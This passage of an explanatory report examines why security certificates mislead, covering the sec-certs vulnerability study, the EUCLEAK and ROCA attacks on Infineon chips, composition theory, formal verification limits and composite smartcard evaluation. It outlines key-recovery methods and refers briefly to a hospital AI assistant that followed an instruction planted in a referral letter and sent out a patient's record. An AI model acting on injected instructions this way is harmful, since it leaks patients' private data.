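These cases all involve particular products, but misreading a certificate's date is a more general problem. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) measured part of it in *sec-certs*. They collected the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, of which 1,631 were active and the rest archived, and then looked for publicly known vulnerabilities in the certified products.

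No official list links certificates to vulnerabilities, so the team wrote a program to match them. It compared the product names on the certificates with those in the US National Vulnerability Database, which records the products each vulnerability affects. The program accepted a match only if the manufacturer was identical, the version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of the matches correct.

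The program found 3,114 vulnerabilities in 362 certified products. About 41% were public before the certification date, and 59% became public afterwards. The 59% appears to be the "six in ten" that Bakhtina, who works at the same university, cited to Zorz. Makers may have already patched some of the 41% in the certified versions, and certification documents often don't say which patches a version includes, so the figure doesn't show how often laboratories approved products with known vulnerabilities.

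These figures exclude smartcards. Smartcard makers seldom report flaws to the public database, and the program found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the whole category, affecting 23 certificates in total. Leaving smartcards out was sensible, but the statistics therefore don't describe the products that laboratories usually examine most thoroughly.

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products with a higher EAL had fewer published vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 if two orderings are unrelated and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other. The correlation between EAL and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between EAL and the vulnerabilities' average severity was −0.28, so products with a higher EAL tended to have less severe vulnerabilities.

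The data don't establish that a higher EAL prevents the worst mistakes, though they are consistent with it. Makers choose high levels for certain kinds of product, and those products may be simpler to begin with. Researchers also look for flaws more in popular software than in obscure devices, which affects how many are found whatever the EAL. Among individual requirements, a more demanding vulnerability assessment was associated with lower severity (−0.34). The requirement for handling reported flaws, which both Windows 2000 and Hikvision's cameras met, showed no such association. This may be because makers with good procedures for handling flaws also publish more of them.

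An active certificate is weak evidence that nobody has found a flaw in the product since it was certified. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, which suggests they were withdrawn early. Only two belonged to products with a matched vulnerability. They infer that early withdrawals mostly have other causes, though the public records give no reasons.

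Makers can also issue a maintenance update, which extends a certificate to a slightly changed product without a full new evaluation. The team read 25 updates for products in which vulnerabilities had come to light since certification. One left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Another, issued three years after the product was first certified, fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before certification. Several updates dismissed vulnerabilities as outside the target of evaluation, with the reasons given only in an unpublished analysis. Some of those dismissals may be correct, but customers cannot check them.

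The study's main limitation is that its program can't tell which parts of a product the laboratory evaluated, so it treats the whole product as certified and counts flaws in excluded parts too. Janovsky and colleagues call this technically an error, but think it generally matches what users expect. The totals therefore give a fair idea of the flaws customers will encounter if they assume the certificate covers the whole product, but they don't reliably show how often laboratories miss flaws in the parts they examine. Counting excluded parts raises the totals, but the database also lacks many vulnerabilities, so the researchers regard their count as a lower bound.

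### EUCLEAK, a flaw inside the boundary

In September 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, published an attack on secure elements made by Infineon. These small chips store secret keys and are meant to protect them even from someone who has the chip on a workbench. YubiKey 5 Series devices, which people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they log in, contain these chips. The attack lets someone who borrows a YubiKey make a working copy of its login key.

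Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, exploited the way the chip calculates digital signatures. The chip holds a long-term private key *d*. For each signature it also picks a fresh secret number *k*, from which it derives a public number *r*. With *h* as the hash of the message and *N* as a fixed public number, the second half of the signature is

*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

Multiplying both sides by *k* and solving for *d* gives

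*d* = *r*<sup>−1</sup>(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

Anyone who has the message and its signature knows everything on the right except *k*, so an attacker who learns *k* for a single signature can calculate the private key.

To produce a signature, the chip computes *k*<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse of *k*. Infineon's software did this with a version of Euclid's algorithm whose running time depended on the numbers involved. Roche placed a small probe over the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions and worked out the timings from them. He had first studied the method on a smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, because he could load known keys onto it and check his guesses.

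The attack takes a few minutes with the opened device and then about a day of computation, which Roche thinks an attacker could cut to less than an hour. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. The attacker also needs the victim's password if the account uses one. Roche advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, since logging in without such a device leaves them more exposed to phishing.

The flaw had been in Infineon's chips for more than 14 years. During that time, by Roche's estimate, the chips and the vulnerable part of the software went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and just under 30 certificate maintenances. The evaluations included vulnerability assessments at the highest or second-highest of five levels. Roche reported the flaw in April 2024, and Infineon then developed a patch. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7, released that May, use different cryptographic software.

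Nobody had misread these certificates, but the private key could still leak. The certified object included the cryptographic software, and keeping the key secret was the chip's main purpose. The evaluators were supposed to consider attackers with physical access, and the certificates were still active. A buyer who compared all four parts of the scope with the intended use would have found a good match.

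The 80 evaluations were not independent searches for the flaw, so missing it that many times is probably less damning than it sounds. Many of the evaluations covered related chips with the same software, and according to Janovsky and colleagues the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations. They also point out that makers pay the laboratories, which gives a laboratory a reason to be lenient. But the laboratories could have missed the EUCLEAK flaw without being lenient, because finding and exploiting it took Roche two years. Independent researchers had found serious flaws in certified Infineon chips before, notably ROCA in 2017.

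A misread scope and a failed evaluation need different remedies. League could have learned from Microsoft's own documents that the C2 rating did not cover networking, but a YubiKey buyer could not have learned about the timing of Euclid's algorithm from any document. Protection against failed evaluations has to come from better testing, outside researchers who are free to attack certified products, and designs in which one broken chip does not expose the whole system.

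### The cases side by side

| Case | What the approval covered | How people read it | What happened | What the reading left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 3.5, C2 rating (1995) | A standalone computer with its floppy drive disabled | Windows NT is secure enough for a defence network | An agency chose it for 6,500 nodes; a consultant bypassed its controls with a floppy disk | Object and conditions: no networking, no booting from floppies |
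| Windows 2000, EAL4 (2002) | Three editions with one service pack and one hotfix, among cooperative users | A general measure of how secure Windows is | Experts argued publicly over what the certificate was worth | Conditions: no hostile users, no systems under other management |
| USB drives, FIPS 140-2 (2009–2010) | The cryptographic module | The drive keeps its files secret | SySS read the files without the password | Object: the password program on the computer |
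| PIN terminals (2008) | Visa's approval, plus an unpublished Common Criteria evaluation | A Common Criteria certificate | Researchers tapped card details and PINs with a wire | Status: GCHQ knew of no certificate. The testing arguably failed too |
| Products in the *sec-certs* study (2023) | One version at one date | The product has no known flaws today | 59% of the matched vulnerabilities became public after certification | Date |
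| Infineon chips, EUCLEAK (2024) | The chip and its cryptographic software, against attackers with physical access | The same | Roche extracted a private key | Nothing: about 80 evaluations missed the flaw |

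## Why can secure parts make an insecure whole?

The agency that chose Windows NT for a defence network misread a rating, and the laboratories that examined Infineon's chips missed a flaw. Even if laboratories test every part thoroughly and buyers read the certification documents in full, a system can leak information because its parts may not be secure in combination.

### Assumptions and guarantees

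A component's certificate guarantees certain properties if certain assumptions hold. For Hikvision's camera, the assumptions included an isolated network, and the guarantees included a signature check on new firmware.

Now take a system with *n* components, whose owner wants some property *P*, for example that only entitled people can read patient records. The certificates establish *P* only under two conditions. First, another component's guarantee or an action by the user must secure every assumption from *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>n</sub>. Second, the guarantees must together imply the property:

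*G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub> and … and *G*<sub>n</sub> ⇒ *P*

If a component's assumption is false, its certificate doesn't apply and its guarantee may fail. If all the assumptions are true but the guarantees together don't provide *P*, every component does what its maker promised and the owner still doesn't get *P*. This happened to the hospital whose AI assistant sent out a patient's record. The same reasoning applies to any system of interacting parts, including teams of AI agents.

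Assumptions that depend on each other need extra care. Suppose the maker of a mail filter promises that it passes on only clean files if the archive sends it only clean files, and the archive's maker promises that the archive sends only clean files if the filter does. Both promises are true even if every file in both places is infected, because neither covers that case. To rule it out, someone has to show that both components start out clean and that neither can be the first to pass on an infected file.

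### A leak between two correct parts

Suppose a hospital has an export tool that sends patient records to an off-site backup. The tool is guaranteed to encrypt every record before sending it. The hospital also has a program for its waiting-room screens that receives encrypted bulletins, decrypts them with the hospital's key and displays the text. The program's maker assumed that it would never receive anything secret, which is reasonable for a program that shows opening hours.

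A technician then sets the export tool to save its files in a shared folder that the display program reads. The export tool encrypts a patient's record as specified. The display program, also working as specified, decrypts the record and shows it on the waiting-room screen.

Neither program has a bug, and a laboratory that tested them separately would find nothing wrong. Connecting them made the display program's assumption false, and none of the export tool's guarantees made it true. The hospital could fix this by giving the two programs different keys or by putting a filter in front of the display program. The maker of the export tool could also guarantee that records go only to the backup. A composite evaluation checks some assumptions of this kind for one pair of layers, such as a smartcard's software and its chip, but nobody had evaluated these two programs together.

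### More connections than parts

Such problems could add up quickly. Suppose that each of ten components has a 99% chance of being free of serious flaws, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%. But ten components form 45 pairs. If each pair has an interface with the same 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all 55 components and interfaces are sound is 0.99<sup>55</sup>, or about 58%. With twenty components, which form 190 pairs, the chance falls to about 12%.

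The 99% figure is invented, and few systems connect every part to every other. Flaws are also unlikely to be independent, since related products often share software, as Infineon's chips did. With ten components and 45 interfaces, the chance that the system has no flaws would be 99% if all the flaws always occurred together and 45% if no two ever did. Regardless of these assumptions, the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, while most certificates cover only the parts.

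### Checking at the ends

Network engineers encountered this problem early. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that copies a file from computer A's disk to computer B's. The disk may return wrong data, the software may copy it incorrectly, and the processor or memory may have a temporary fault. The network may lose or change data, and either computer may crash partway through.

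Saltzer and colleagues preferred a single check at the end over strengthening each step separately. Computer A stores the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If the two numbers differ, A tries again. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of the five dangers, so the program would need this check anyway. With the check in place, a better network only reduces the number of retries.

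"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at M.I.T., where the gateways between local networks verified a checksum each time data travelled from one gateway to the next. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable, but the data was unprotected while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. The source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and the owners of the corrupted files had to compare them by hand with old printed listings. A certificate for the links between the gateways would have been accurate, but it would not have covered the fault inside the gateway.

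Saltzer and colleagues still thought the parts mattered. If a network loses one message in a hundred, the chance that a long file arrives intact falls exponentially with its length, and the program could retry almost forever. They called their argument a guideline, "not an absolute rule", and warned designers to identify the ends carefully. For example, data encrypted by the network becomes readable again when it reaches the receiving computer, before the right program has it. The two programs can close that gap by encrypting the data themselves. That would not have helped the hospital with the AI assistant, because the assistant was one of those programs and was allowed to read the record.

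Secrecy is also harder to check at the ends than accuracy. Computer B can compare a checksum and ask for the file again, but it can't tell from the file it received whether a third party also got a copy, and resending the file wouldn't undo the leak. Confidence in secrecy therefore has to come from reasoning about how information can flow through the system.

### Noninterference

The best-known definition of secure information flow is noninterference, from Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. It divides a system's inputs and outputs into "high", such as secret files, and "low", such as what an ordinary user types and sees. High-level activity must not affect what low-level users see. More exactly, for any sequence of inputs *s*, let purge(*s*) be the same sequence with all the high-level inputs removed. The system is secure if

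low(*s*) = low(purge(*s*))

where low(*s*) is the low-level output that *s* produces.

This works only for deterministic systems, in which the inputs fully determine the outputs. For other systems, researchers have used a generalisation called deducibility security, under which a low-level user can never rule out any sequence of high-level inputs. Daryl McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) examines whether such properties still hold when systems are connected. *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (1996), which McCullough wrote with Brackin, Foley and others, gives a counterexample with two systems, A and B.

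Each system receives and sends any number of high-level messages. After a low-level "stop" signal, it outputs at the low level whether it has handled an odd or an even number of these messages. Each system is secure on its own. A low-level user who sees "odd" learns nothing about the high-level inputs, because the system could have sent one more or one fewer high-level message.

The engineers connect the two systems, so that every high-level message one sends goes to the other. Both systems count these shared messages, so their announcements can differ only if a high-level message came from outside. Suppose that A and B exchange three messages and an outside user sends one to A. A has handled four and announces "even", while B has handled three and announces "odd". A low-level user who compares the announcements learns that somebody with high-level access has been active. This is a small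 leak, but Brackin and colleagues note that it isn't difficult to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

They traced the problem to system B, where a high-level input followed immediately by "stop" has a different effect from "stop" alone. A stronger property, restrictiveness, rules this out by requiring that a high-level input never change anything that affects later low-level behaviour. If two systems are restrictive, so is any system made by connecting them, a result McCullough (1990) presented in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*.

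Whether weaker properties still hold when systems are combined depends on how the systems are connected. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) distinguishes systems placed side by side, in a cascade, where one feeds the next, and with feedback, where signals also travel back. Separability, under which high-level and low-level activity are as independent as if they ran on separate machines, holds in all three arrangements. A version of noninterference for nondeterministic systems holds in a cascade but not always with feedback, which the odd-and-even example has. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when systems are combined without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback.

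Some security properties always carry over from the parts to the whole, but Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, argued that these properties may impose needlessly strong requirements on each component. Their alternative takes account of how the components are connected. It also states what each component relies on and guarantees, as product certificates do.

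McLean identified a deeper obstacle to combining guarantees about secrecy. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport had found a general principle for combining specifications made of assumptions and required behaviour. It applies to properties that one can judge from a single run of a system, such as "no record leaves unencrypted". It doesn't apply to noninterference and related properties, because they depend on what else the system could have done. For example, a system that can produce every conceivable sequence of events reveals nothing. A programmer could build a version that produces only the sequences in which each secret input reappears as a public output. This version publishes every secret, but a tester who compared each run with the original design would find no violation, because the design allows every sequence.

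These theorems concern mathematical models, and none of the certificates discussed so far certifies noninterference. The theorems show that a buyer can't conclude that a system keeps its secrets because its parts do, without looking at how the parts are connected. They don't show that most real combinations leak.

### Bugs around verified programs

Practical evidence comes from formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof is stronger evidence about a component than almost any certificate offers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent when machines fail.

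The researchers read the code, tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", which connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. During the study, which took more than eight months, they also looked specifically for mistakes in the servers' protocols, the hardest part to get right, but found none.

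Many of the shim bugs came from false assumptions. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. In Verdi, spaces and line breaks separated commands, but the server didn't check for them in clients' data, so a client could hide a second command inside the first and the server would execute both. The instruction in the hospital's referral letter exploited a similar confusion between data and commands.

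A specification bug in IronFleet shows that a proof can succeed without covering what users expect. Users normally expect such a system to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they had set out to prove. Both sides can be right, but a user who expected the feature would have had no proof of it.

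Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on source code, so they may have missed flaws elsewhere. But they also checked known bugs in mature unverified systems and found many in the protocols, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no shim bugs.

A dispute in 2026 followed a similar pattern. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported 13 vulnerabilities in two encryption libraries that their maker advertised as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mix-up that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. According to *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, the maker answered that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". That answer, Karthikeyan Bhargavan's *The strengths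 and limits of formal verification* (2026), also accepted the need to be precise about what a proof covers, and Bhargavan began revising the documentation.

The maker's answer addresses the nine bugs in unverified code, but others remain. In *The Verification Facade* (2026), Symbolic Software counted 16 in total, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. A program that follows a wrong specification arguably has no bug in its verified code. A false proof is more serious, because it removes the reason for calling the code verified.

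Wrong specifications are easy to write. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, gives an example from FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. One routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version but wrong for the larger ones. The program passed every proof, and only tests against known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) applies the same point to system design, arguing that if the specification puts the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts in the wrong place, a proof will confirm the misplaced boundary.

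### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 microkernel is probably the best-known verified component. A kernel is the core part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. The project has proved that seL4's C code behaves as its specification requires. For some configurations, it has also proved that one program can't alter another's data, block its access to resources or learn its secrets without permission.

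seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. The proofs take for granted about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the correct handling of the processor's caches. For memory protection, the developers had to list the necessary conditions themselves, and the proof doesn't force that list to be complete. On some processors a tool verifies the compiled program as well, so users there no longer have to trust the compiler.

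Two other assumptions matter most to someone building a system. First, the proofs assume that devices such as disk controllers and network cards are absent or well behaved, because these devices can often write to memory without going through the processor and so could overwrite the kernel. According to a reply on the seL4 mailing list, the kernel can't generally enforce this assumption, so the builder has to validate it for each system. Second, the secrecy proof covers only the channels in the hardware model, which leaves out timing, the channel used in the attack on Infineon's chips.

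The builder must also configure the kernel correctly. If someone gives two supposedly isolated programs permission to write to each other's memory, the proof that they can't interfere no longer applies. The project offers a verified tool that sets up permissions from a written description, but only for some configurations.

The seL4 developers report no functional-correctness defects in the kernel's verified code since the first proof in 2009. In the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code, and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. These self-reported results agree with what Fonseca and colleagues found in other people's systems. The developers argue that a complete list of assumptions is a strength, because a reviewer can then concentrate on a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines. That is true for a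 reviewer who has the list and the skill to check it, but most people who buy a device containing seL4 have neither.

### Proofs across layers

One way to address flaws between parts is to prove the parts and their connections correct together. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) did this for a small device in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*. They represented the application, device drivers, compiler and processor as one mathematical object and proved that the whole behaved correctly. They argued that bugs arise when the developers of neighbouring layers work from subtly different assumptions. If both layers have proofs against the same formal description of their interface, a mismatch makes one of the proofs fail.

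The device was a lightbulb, named in the title of an earlier talk, *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (2020). A follow-up, *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024), covered all the software on a small server that changes one bit of stored information when it receives a properly authenticated message. It used different languages and methods for different parts and joined the results in a single theorem. Both systems were simple by design, so it was reasonable to doubt that the approach would extend to an ordinary operating system.

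That doubt is weaker since Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that was not written with verification in mind. It runs on several processor cores at once and has a file system that must survive power cuts. They worked from the compiled program, so they didn't have to trust a compiler, and used a detailed model of the RISC-V processor published by the organisation that maintains its design. AI agents wrote most of the proof under their direction. The proof took 102 days and came to about 1.6 million lines, or some 240 for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model.

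Their main theorem concerns what the user sees. If the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or a listed error message. The proof had to cover start-up, interrupts, memory management, and devices that write to memory directly. Several of these are assumptions in the seL4 proofs.

The theorem applies to a model of the hardware, parts of which the researchers wrote themselves, and a real chip may differ. It rules out wrong output but doesn't guarantee any output, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. If the user overwrites the command interpreter, the theorem no longer limits what appears on the screen, although the kernel itself stays intact. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also haven't proved noninterference, so one program might still learn another's secrets. The seL4 project has proved secrecy, but it assumes well-behaved devices, whereas the xv6 proof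 includes the devices.

Proofs that span layers can also be wrong. *Cerisier* (2026), which presents a method for proving properties of software that relies on remote attestation, cites an earlier design called VRASED. VRASED's developers verified hardware and software components with a combination of techniques, but other researchers later found errors in the verification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a false proof that was accepted because two trusted programs used in proof checking read the same text differently. It recommends testing any two such programs against each other.

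Before proving anything about the hospital, someone would have to do the harder work of writing down in logic who may see which record and under what circumstances, and modeling every part that handles the record, including the clerks and the AI assistant. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from a published model of their processor, but nobody has a comparable model of what a language model will do with a letter.

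## When can approval of a part count towards approval of the whole?

Few buyers can commission a proof that covers every layer of a system, but in some industries assessors have rules for relying on an earlier approval of one part of a larger product. Smartcard laboratories reuse a chip's assessment results when they examine the finished card. Aviation authorities approve whole aircraft and give limited credit for software they have accepted before. US government agencies authorise whole computer systems, which can inherit protections from a cloud provider.

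### From chip to finished card

A passport or bank card contains a chip, an operating system and one or more applications, often from different companies. Under the EUCC's rules (EUR-Lex, 2025), such a product is a composite product if it depends on the security functions of an underlying product that already has a certificate, and a laboratory evaluates the two together.

A laboratory first attacks the chip, for example by measuring its power consumption or disturbing it with a laser, and a certification body issues a certificate if the chip resists the attacks. The chip maker also writes a guide for programmers, because the chip can resist some attacks only with help from the software. If a laser pulse can make the chip skip an instruction, the guide may include a requirement to carry out every important check twice. European certification bodies share rules for this process in the Joint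 Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024). Under these rules, each requirement in the guide must make clear what the programmer has to do and which attack this prevents.

The first laboratory also has to tell the second which attacks it tried. Its full technical report usually contains trade secrets, so the laboratory compiles a shorter version, officially the "ETR for composite evaluation" and here called the handover report. According to Common Criteria, the handover report identifies the chip's exact version and configuration, outlines its design and lists the sites that developed and produced it. It also summarises the attack methods that the laboratory considered and the results. Where the software has to supply part of the defence against an attack, the report must describe that attack in enough detail for the second laboratory to reproduce it.

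The software developer receives the chip's security target, guide and certification report, but not the handover report. The chip maker controls the release of the handover report, which goes only to the second laboratory and its certification body. A company that merely pays for the card's evaluation gets only the chip's certification report.

The developer then shows how the software meets each requirement in the chip's guide. If the software doesn't meet one, the developer must explain why the card is still secure. The second laboratory checks this evidence, that the two security targets are consistent, and that the card contains the right versions of the chip and software. Finally, it tests the finished card and looks for ways to attack the combination. It can reuse the first laboratory's results for the chip, but it can't simply add the software's results to them.

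This process addresses the problem of assumptions and guarantees. The guide lists the chip's assumptions about the software, and the second laboratory checks that the software satisfies them. The resulting assurance level applies to the whole card. The maker can choose any level, although the rules normally expect the chip's level to be at least as high as the card's.

The process can also be repeated. Once a chip and its operating system share a certificate, another company can add an application and treat the two lower layers as its base. If the application also uses the chip directly, the laboratory examining the application needs the chip's handover report as well.

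### The 18-month rule

A handover report goes out of date as attackers learn new methods, so the Joint Interpretation Library allows laboratories to reuse one for at most 18 months. The second laboratory must submit its own report, with the full results of its attacks, within that time. In a chain of several layers, the 18 months run from the oldest handover report.

After 18 months the chip needs a reassessment. This usually means a new search for vulnerabilities and new attacks, but the chip's certification body can instead confirm that the old results still hold. The card's certification body can demand an earlier reassessment if a major new attack appears.

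A chip's certificate can be valid for five years, so it often outlasts the handover report. Once the report has expired, a shop can still rely on the certificate to sell the chip, but a laboratory can't base a further evaluation on it. The equivalent document for the EUCC is ENISA's *Composite product evaluation and certification for CC:2022* (2025), last updated in December 2025.

### Combinations without a method

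A smartcard is an easy case, because the software depends on the chip but not the reverse. Common Criteria calls this the layered model and describes two others. In the network model, two products communicate over a channel, as when an application looks up a user on a separate server. In the embedded model, one component sits inside another with little or no separation, like a software library in a larger program. Either part may then be able to bypass or change the other's protections.

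The standard provides evaluation techniques only for the layered model. For networks, it warns that the two products' access rules may not fit together, that one product's assumptions about the other may be false, and that connecting them can have side effects such as leaking encryption keys. It tells whoever combines the products to document such problems and find ways to reduce them, but gives no procedure for combining two certificates into one.

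Even for layers there is a weaker alternative, *composed* evaluation, which examines how two products interact after laboratories have evaluated them separately. ISO/IEC define three packages for it, from "structurally composed" to "methodically composed, tested and reviewed". Composed evaluation covers only attackers with up to "enhanced-basic" ability, the second-lowest of four grades. Makers of passports and bank cards need protection against the most capable attackers, so they use composite evaluation, which has no such limit.

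The hospital's mail server, records database and AI assistant are connected in a network. A laboratory could in principle evaluate all of them as a single target of evaluation, but it would have no standard method for deriving the result from the products' separate certificates.

### Many cards, few chips

Janovsky and colleagues measured how much certified products rely on each other. They linked one product to another whenever the first product's certification report or security target mentioned the second's certificate number. They found 2,712 links among 5,394 products.

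A link can mean that a product reuses a component or evaluation results, or only that it replaces an older version. To tell these apart, two researchers labelled 400 of the links by hand after reading the documents behind them. They used half of the labels to train a program that classifies a link mainly by the sentences around the certificate number, and the other half to test it. The researchers estimated the program's error rate at about 10%.

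Composite evaluation is well established for smartcards but rare elsewhere. About 62% of smartcards reuse certified components, compared with 12% of related devices, such as those for digital signatures, and only 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. Operating systems seldom rely on certified components, even though they contain far more code than smartcards.

Many certified smartcards depend on the same few chips. One Infineon chip, certified in 2012, underlies 77 other products, either directly or through another product. In November 2023, 23% of all smartcards with a valid certificate relied on just ten chips. Components that more products relied on tended to have higher assurance levels, though the correlation was weak (0.23).

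To estimate how far a serious flaw would spread, the researchers picked the most widely used product in each group of linked products. They left out the largest group because its 707 products were too many to check by hand. They then read the documents behind 245 references that led to the chosen products. In 170 cases (69%), the referring product contained the whole of the other product, which is how a flaw would most likely spread. A product that contains a flawed chip may never use the flawed function, so the 69% figure estimates exposure rather than actual harm.

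The study also compared how countries apply the 18-month rule. The underlying certificate was more than 18 months old in 1% of Dutch composite evaluations, 19% of French ones and 23% of German ones. The French share fell to 4% for certificates issued since 2020, but the German share showed no similar drop. The researchers had no clear explanation for the differences.

These violation figures are approximate because they are based on the age of the chip's certificate on the day the card received its own, but the rule limits the time between the handover report and the second laboratory's submission. A laboratory that submitted its report in month 17 would have complied, even if the certification body then took three months to issue the certificate. The method could also miss some violations, because the handover report is older than the chip's certificate. Certification bodies don't publish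 every reassessment either. The gap between the Netherlands and Germany is probably too large to be explained by these problems, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

The documents for a few products cited components whose certificates had already expired or been withdrawn. The researchers' program flagged 40 cases, but 17 came from wrong dates on the official website, and further checks left 14 products. Eight were versions of the KoCoBox MED+, a device that connects German medical practices to the national health network. Their documents cited a smartcard whose certificate was archived almost three years before the latest KoCoBox version was certified. The public documents don't show whether nobody updated the reference or the laboratory accepted an outdated component.

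### ROCA, one library in many products

The Infineon chip that underlies 77 other products contained a flawed software library for generating encryption keys. The flaw became known in 2017 as ROCA, short for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack".

The library made keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key starts with two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. Their product *N* is part of the public key, and the method is secure only if nobody can work out *p* and *q* from *N*. The primes therefore need to be unpredictable. Nemec, Sýs and colleagues (2017), who discovered the flaw, found that Infineon's library produced only primes of the form

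*p* = *kM* + (65537<sup>*a*</sup> mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed number, the product of the first few dozen primes, and only *k* and *a* vary from key to key. For the shortest keys, with 256-bit primes, *k* has about 37 bits and *a* about 62. This allows about 2<sup>99</sup> possible primes, when there should be more than 2<sup>240</sup>.

It would still take far too long to try them all, but a method devised by Don Coppersmith can recover a whole prime from partial information about it. An attacker guesses the remainder that *p* leaves when divided by a suitable factor of *M*, and if the guess is right, the method quickly finds the rest of *p*. Weak keys are also easy to recognise, because both primes leave a power of 65537 when divided by *M*, and so does their product *N*, which is public.

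CRoCS is the security research centre at Masaryk University where some of the discoverers worked. Its *Public disclosure* estimated that renting enough computing power to break a 1,024-bit key would cost $40 to $80, and a 2,048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000. The attacker needs only the public key, not the card. The flawed library had been in certified devices since at least 2012, including some certified at EAL5 or higher and some validated under FIPS 140-2.

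Composite evaluation could not be expected to catch this, because the second laboratory checks whether the card's software uses the chip as the guide requires, and software that used the chip to generate an RSA key was following the guide. Everyone who built on the chip relied on the first laboratory to examine the key generator properly. EUCLEAK later exposed the same kind of dependence on Infineon's software.

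### How Estonia found out

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in the first week of February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public. The affected products included about 800,000 Estonian identity cards, held by more than half of the country's 1.3 million people. Estonians use these cards to sign documents, vote online and log in to nearly 5,000 public and private services.

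Estonia could have learned of the problem in June, when an Austrian incident report went to all EU member states. The report named two affected card products and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library that affected RSA keys. The company it named was the firm that had assembled the cards, not Infineon.

Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the Estonian card from this report by following the references between certificates. The two Austrian products led them to two Infineon chips, and more than a hundred other certificates referred to those chips. The Estonian card was not among them, because it used a different Infineon chip with the same library. To find it, an investigator would have had to realise that the library was the problem, list every chip that contained it, and then find the products built on those chips.

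A search of the official Common Criteria website found only three certificates for the library's name and 32 for its version number. The researchers' program linked 16 certificates directly to the published vulnerability and found another 119 that referred to those 16. The 119 products were not necessarily all vulnerable, but their owners had reason to check.

Accounts differ on who knew about the flaw and when. In IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*, Toomas Hendrik Ilves claimed that neither Infineon nor the card manufacturer, Gemalto, had told Estonia about it. Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reported that Estonian agencies called the earlier information very vague and learned of the vulnerability from the Czech researchers in late August. Postimees' *cyber lollygagging cost the state millions* stated that everyone involved had the relevant information in June.

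The Austrian report is compatible with both newspaper accounts, because it contained a real clue but did not name Estonia's card. Estonia's information system authority, RIA, sided with the agencies in its review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). It concluded that the vendors and the international notification system had both failed, and that the notification system was better suited to incidents that had already caused harm than to newly discovered flaws.

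In early November Estonia suspended the digital certificates, the files that link a card's keys to its holder, on 760,000 cards. By early December about 330,000 cards had received an update, many of them over the internet, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Estonia didn't have to replace all the cards because their software included more than one cryptographic library. RIA acknowledged that the crisis would otherwise have been much worse.

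RIA estimated that the reuse of one library spread the flaw to at least a billion chips worldwide. But uncertified products can also share a library, and then there may be no public references to follow. The certification documents would have been more useful to Estonia if they had listed shared software components in a form that a computer could search.

### Aircraft software has no certificate of its own

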